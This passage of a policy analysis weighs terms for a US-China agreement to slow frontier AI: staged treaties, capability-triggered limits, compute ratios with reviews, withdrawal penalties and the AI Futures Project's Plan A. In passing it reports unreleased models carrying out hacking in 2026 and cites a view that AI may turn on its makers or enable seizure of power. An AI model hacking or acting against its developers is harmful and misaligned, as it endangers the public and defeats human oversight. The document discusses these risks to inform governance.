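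The 2026 talks have covered parts of the first two stages. The incident channel is a modest version of the secure channels, and the understanding on military AI could form part of a joint declaration. Neither government has agreed to report its data centres or announce its training runs. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had proposed five steps that would require little of either government, including a hotline, a regular working group and a promise to publish research on controlling AI. The summit produced something like the hotline and the working group.

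A staged plan can easily stall, because nothing obliges the governments to go on to the next stage. In stage two, the leading side could read China's reports on its data centres and then lose interest in limits. China could reduce this risk by releasing information in parts, each in return for something specific, such as advance notice of American training runs.

Stages also delay the training ban. If each of the first three stages lasted 18 months, starting in September 2026, the ban would begin in March 2031. That is too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

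The first three stages are attractive to China because it can keep building chips during them. Even if it hopes to be stronger later, it can negotiate while it waits, so it gives up little in these stages. But the United States can keep building too, and it is building faster.

The fourth stage would put the two sides on more equal terms than their compute would suggest, because the same training limit applies to both. Chinese developers have already passed that limit, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the permitted amount of training. American laboratories would keep their better existing models and could run more copies of them, but they could not use their extra chips to train larger ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, which is a good reason to expect it to resist the fourth stage.

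### Limits that begin at a stated capability

Governments could also agree now on a limit that takes effect only when AI can do something specific, such as carry out most AI research without human help.

Governments that disagree about the danger of AI could still agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests this in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the AI Futures Project's proposal. Sceptical governments would accept because they expect the events never to happen, and worried governments because they expect them to happen.

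Suppose the leading side would lose 0.3 from a training limit, on a scale where the whole agreement is worth 1. If the limit applies only once AI reaches the stated level, and Washington sees a 10% chance of that happening while the agreement lasts, Washington expects to lose only 0.03. A Chinese government that put the chance at 60% would consider the same promise quite valuable.

As with any pause, China would fare much better under wording that let it keep working until it reached the stated level than under wording that made it stop when the United States got there.

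It is hard to write a test that a motivated developer cannot get around. Finke considers this an unsolved problem and expects disagreement about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. A company close to the threshold would have reason to test its models less rigorously or report late. A test can catch a dangerous model only after it exists, and Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. That would take much more intrusive inspections. The threshold should therefore be some distance below the level that negotiators fear.

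Zvi mainly doubts that anyone would honour the promise, since people have rushed past many earlier red lines in AI with little thought. Events in the summer of 2026 support this doubt. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking by unreleased models, the kind of event that negotiators a few years earlier might well have chosen as a trigger. According to the Center for American Progress, the companies paused training on the new models and largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards. For a trigger to work, governments need the inspectors, equipment and domestic laws in place before it is reached.

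China has shown some interest in a definition of this kind. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that talks should separate "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition that would require both sides to slow down, and widening it later. The two governments have not published a definition.

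China has less reason to delay signing a limit that takes effect only when triggered than one that applies at once, because it could sign without interrupting its chip programme. If the programme failed, China would still have the agreement. But if the trigger came late, both sides would have more compute when the pause began, and each would have less time to respond to a breakout.

### A ratio with a scheduled review

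Governments could fix the ratio of their computing power, as the naval powers fixed the relative size of their fleets in 1922. An example with hypothetical numbers shows who would gain and who would lose.

Suppose the leading side has 90% of the two sides' combined compute and the trailing side has 10%, a gap of 9 to 1. An agreement limits the compute that each may use for training and research, and divides the allowance in the same proportion. Both can keep adding chips to serve customers, so a register of chips shows how the overall gap is changing. After three years, the trailing side's share of all the chips has either risen to 20%, a gap of 4 to 1, or fallen to 5%, a gap of 19 to 1. Without the agreement, its share of research compute would have moved the same way.

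Under a fixed ratio, the trailing side has 10% of research compute whether the gap narrows or widens. Without the agreement, it would have 20% if the gap narrowed and 5% if it widened, and the leading side's share would shift by the same number of percentage points in the opposite direction. The ratio therefore protects the trailing side against falling further behind, but it also removes the benefit of catching up.

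Both sides also gain from a safer race. If each values this as much as 2 points of research compute, and p is the trailing side's estimate of the chance that the gap will narrow, it should sign when

10 × p − 5 × (1 − p) < 2

So p must be below 47%. By the same reasoning, the leading side should sign if it thinks the chance is above 20%.

The two sides could instead agree to review the ratio after three years and move it halfway towards the actual balance of chips. Or they could agree to move it only if the trailing side's share of chips has grown.

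| Term | Trailing side's share if the gap narrows | Its share if the gap widens | Trailing side signs if it puts the chance of narrowing below | Leading side signs if it puts the chance above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 20% | 5% | – | – |
| Fixed ratio | 10% | 10% | 47% | 20% |
| Halfway review | 15% | 7.5% | 60% | 7% |
| Halfway review, upwards only | 15% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

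The halfway review is most useful when each side is optimistic about its own prospects. If the trailing side thinks there is a 55% chance that the gap will narrow and the leading side puts it at 10%, both reject the fixed ratio but accept the halfway review. The upwards-only review is better for the trailing side, but this leading side would refuse it.

Most forecasters doubt that China will close much of the compute gap before 2030. If they are right, a fixed ratio at today's level would be a good deal for China, and a halfway review would be somewhat worse. Chinese officials who trust their own industry's forecasts would prefer the review, because it would give them half of what they expect to gain by waiting and some protection if those forecasts are wrong.

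However, a review lets each side improve its share by adding chips before the count, which is a serious drawback because a larger stock of chips makes a later breakout faster. Negotiators could limit this by capping the total as well as the ratio, or by averaging the counts over several years. On the other hand, a side that gets credit only for registered chips has a reason to declare chips it might otherwise hide, including smuggled ones.

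The formula also needs to be in the original text. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a review conference every three years, but amendments need the consensus of an executive council that includes both the United States and China, so either could block a change that favoured the other. A Chinese government that accepted a low share in exchange for a promise to review it would have no guarantee of a higher one later.

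### Leaving the agreement

Finke recommends a fixed term of five years. The conditions for relaxing the limits would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties still could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

An agreement signed in 2027 would thus last until 2032 or 2034. By then, China's lithography and memory industries may have matured, so China could renegotiate at about the time it would have chosen if it had waited. A fixed term is probably the simplest answer to the fear of permanent second place. But American officials can make the same calculation and might insist that the agreement also restrict new chip factories. Finke also notes that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing for a burst of training.

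A country might also want to leave early. Finke's withdrawal clause would require four months' notice, to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre. About 72% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence.

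An easy exit can destroy the benefit of signing early, even for a trailing side that doesn't know how strong it will become. In the earlier example, the trailing side was equally likely to turn out strong or weak. It could expect 0.30 by waiting and 0.35 by signing at once, while the leader could expect 0.60 and 0.65. With a free exit, a strong trailing side would leave and get 0.45 by racing, and the leader would get only 0.35. The leader's average would fall to 0.50, so it would rather wait. The most it could offer a weak trailing side that stays is 0.15, which brings the trailing side's average to 0.30, the same as waiting.

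A moderate penalty solves this. If the penalty for leaving is slightly more than 0.10, a trailing side that turns out strong does better by staying, and the original bargain holds. A review can also solve it by giving the trailing side 0.45 if it turns out strong and 0.25 if it turns out weak. This still averages 0.35, and a strong side has nothing to gain by leaving. The draft treaty's penalty is far heavier than necessary. A country that had to surrender its chip industry to leave would have good reason to wait to join until it was sure it wanted to stay.

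A heavy penalty for withdrawing is also likely to bind the weaker country more than the stronger one. Enforcing the removal of data centres from the United States would take great confidence. Exit rules can fail even against a weak country. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind, and left in 2003. Many members still do not recognise its departure, but it has nuclear weapons anyway. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

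### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, combines several of these terms. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the main terms. Companies would publish how they design and train their models, so firms in several countries could catch up with the leaders. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check. *Introducing Plan A* says the two governments would also set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at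 about the level of the best human experts.

Plan A would remove much of China's fear of ending up second. It does more than the knowledge-sharing bargain described earlier, in which the gap stayed constant, because it is meant to let the trailing side catch up. In return, China would have to open its research and let American auditors into its data centres. If China believed the promise that it would catch up, it would have little to gain by waiting for parity before making an agreement.

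The leading side would be protected because both countries would lose their new data centres if the deal collapsed. Each could have a switch to disable the other's chips. They could also build within easy reach of each other, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought reports that under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If all the new compute were destroyed, each country would still have a reserve equal to its compute before the deal, which would restore the American advantage of ten to one.

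This return to the old ratio may reassure Washington, but it gives China only a weak threat. To punish American cheating, China would have to destroy its own position as well as America's, and its share of the world's compute would fall from 20% to 8%. Forethought doubts that either country would do this, because by then much of each economy would depend on AI and robots. An American government that regretted the deal might even see an advantage in triggering the destruction. China would still be better placed than before, though, because it would keep what it had learned from a decade of open research.

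Friedman argues that the arrangement could also be dangerous because vulnerable data centres, unlike nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, invite seizure or a hasty attack during a false alarm. Friedman also objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, when they are sovereign countries with their own interests.

Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle disagreements before they reached that point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, quotes a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to the ban. The post argues that governments would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without a better procedure for settling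 disputes. Kokotajlo replies that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation.

Scher and colleagues' draft contains a procedure for handling alleged violations. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An inspection of the suspected site can follow, but the executive council must approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators would need to fix this before either side could rely on the procedure.

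The biggest problem with Plan A may be its date. The deal comes in 2029, only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he considered 2030 a long timeline, and his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, the deal would come too late to prevent the rapid surge it is meant to stop.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

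### Whether both governments could accept such terms

Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that a shared danger does not mean both sides would accept the same bargain. The plan gives China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but Washington is most likely to reject them. Beijing would probably reject a deal that kept a decisive American advantage, because it would see the deal as containment. Better inspections would not help, since the two sides would still disagree about who should be ahead.

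Zvi quotes a commentator who thinks China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. Zvi concludes that there may be no terms both sides would accept, but adds that many past agreements looked impossible for the same reason until a crisis changed what governments wanted. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it strengthens China too much.

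An argument Kokotajlo makes in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) partly answers the objection. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm it, but he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under current conditions. Superintelligence could also let a president or a company take control of the United States. An American government that believed this would gain from a slowdown even if China caught up, because being first would no longer be worth much.

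In the bargaining model discussed earlier, a leader that sees a large enough danger accepts equality no matter how far ahead it is. Whether Friedman or Kokotajlo is right therefore depends on how much danger the leader sees. American policy in late 2026 looks more like Friedman's case, in which the leader sees a small danger. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

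China's willingness is uncertain too. Plan A assumes that Beijing will want an enforced tie because it is behind in AI. The forum post points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, and may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI will decide its future. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to want the deal if it caught up, but says the United States would have more. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

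Friedman prefers narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic laws that outlast a change of leader. These terms are close to the draft treaty's first three stages. They would be easier to agree on than Plan A, but they might not slow AI development in time.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American ones.

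This order suits the trailing side, which would see the leader's restraint before committing itself. The order would also meet the second condition in the CCTV post, that Washington show its rules bind American companies before asking China to accept any. The leading side would take the first risk, but by the estimates in Gan's model, it could halt for up to a year before China overtook it.

China could encourage Washington to move first by publicly promising to match, within a fixed number of months, any verified limit the United States places on its own laboratories. China would have no obligation until the United States acted. The promise could also include matched safety research, which in Gan's model makes a pause last longer. It would address Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause, which Washington currently gives as its reason for not pausing.
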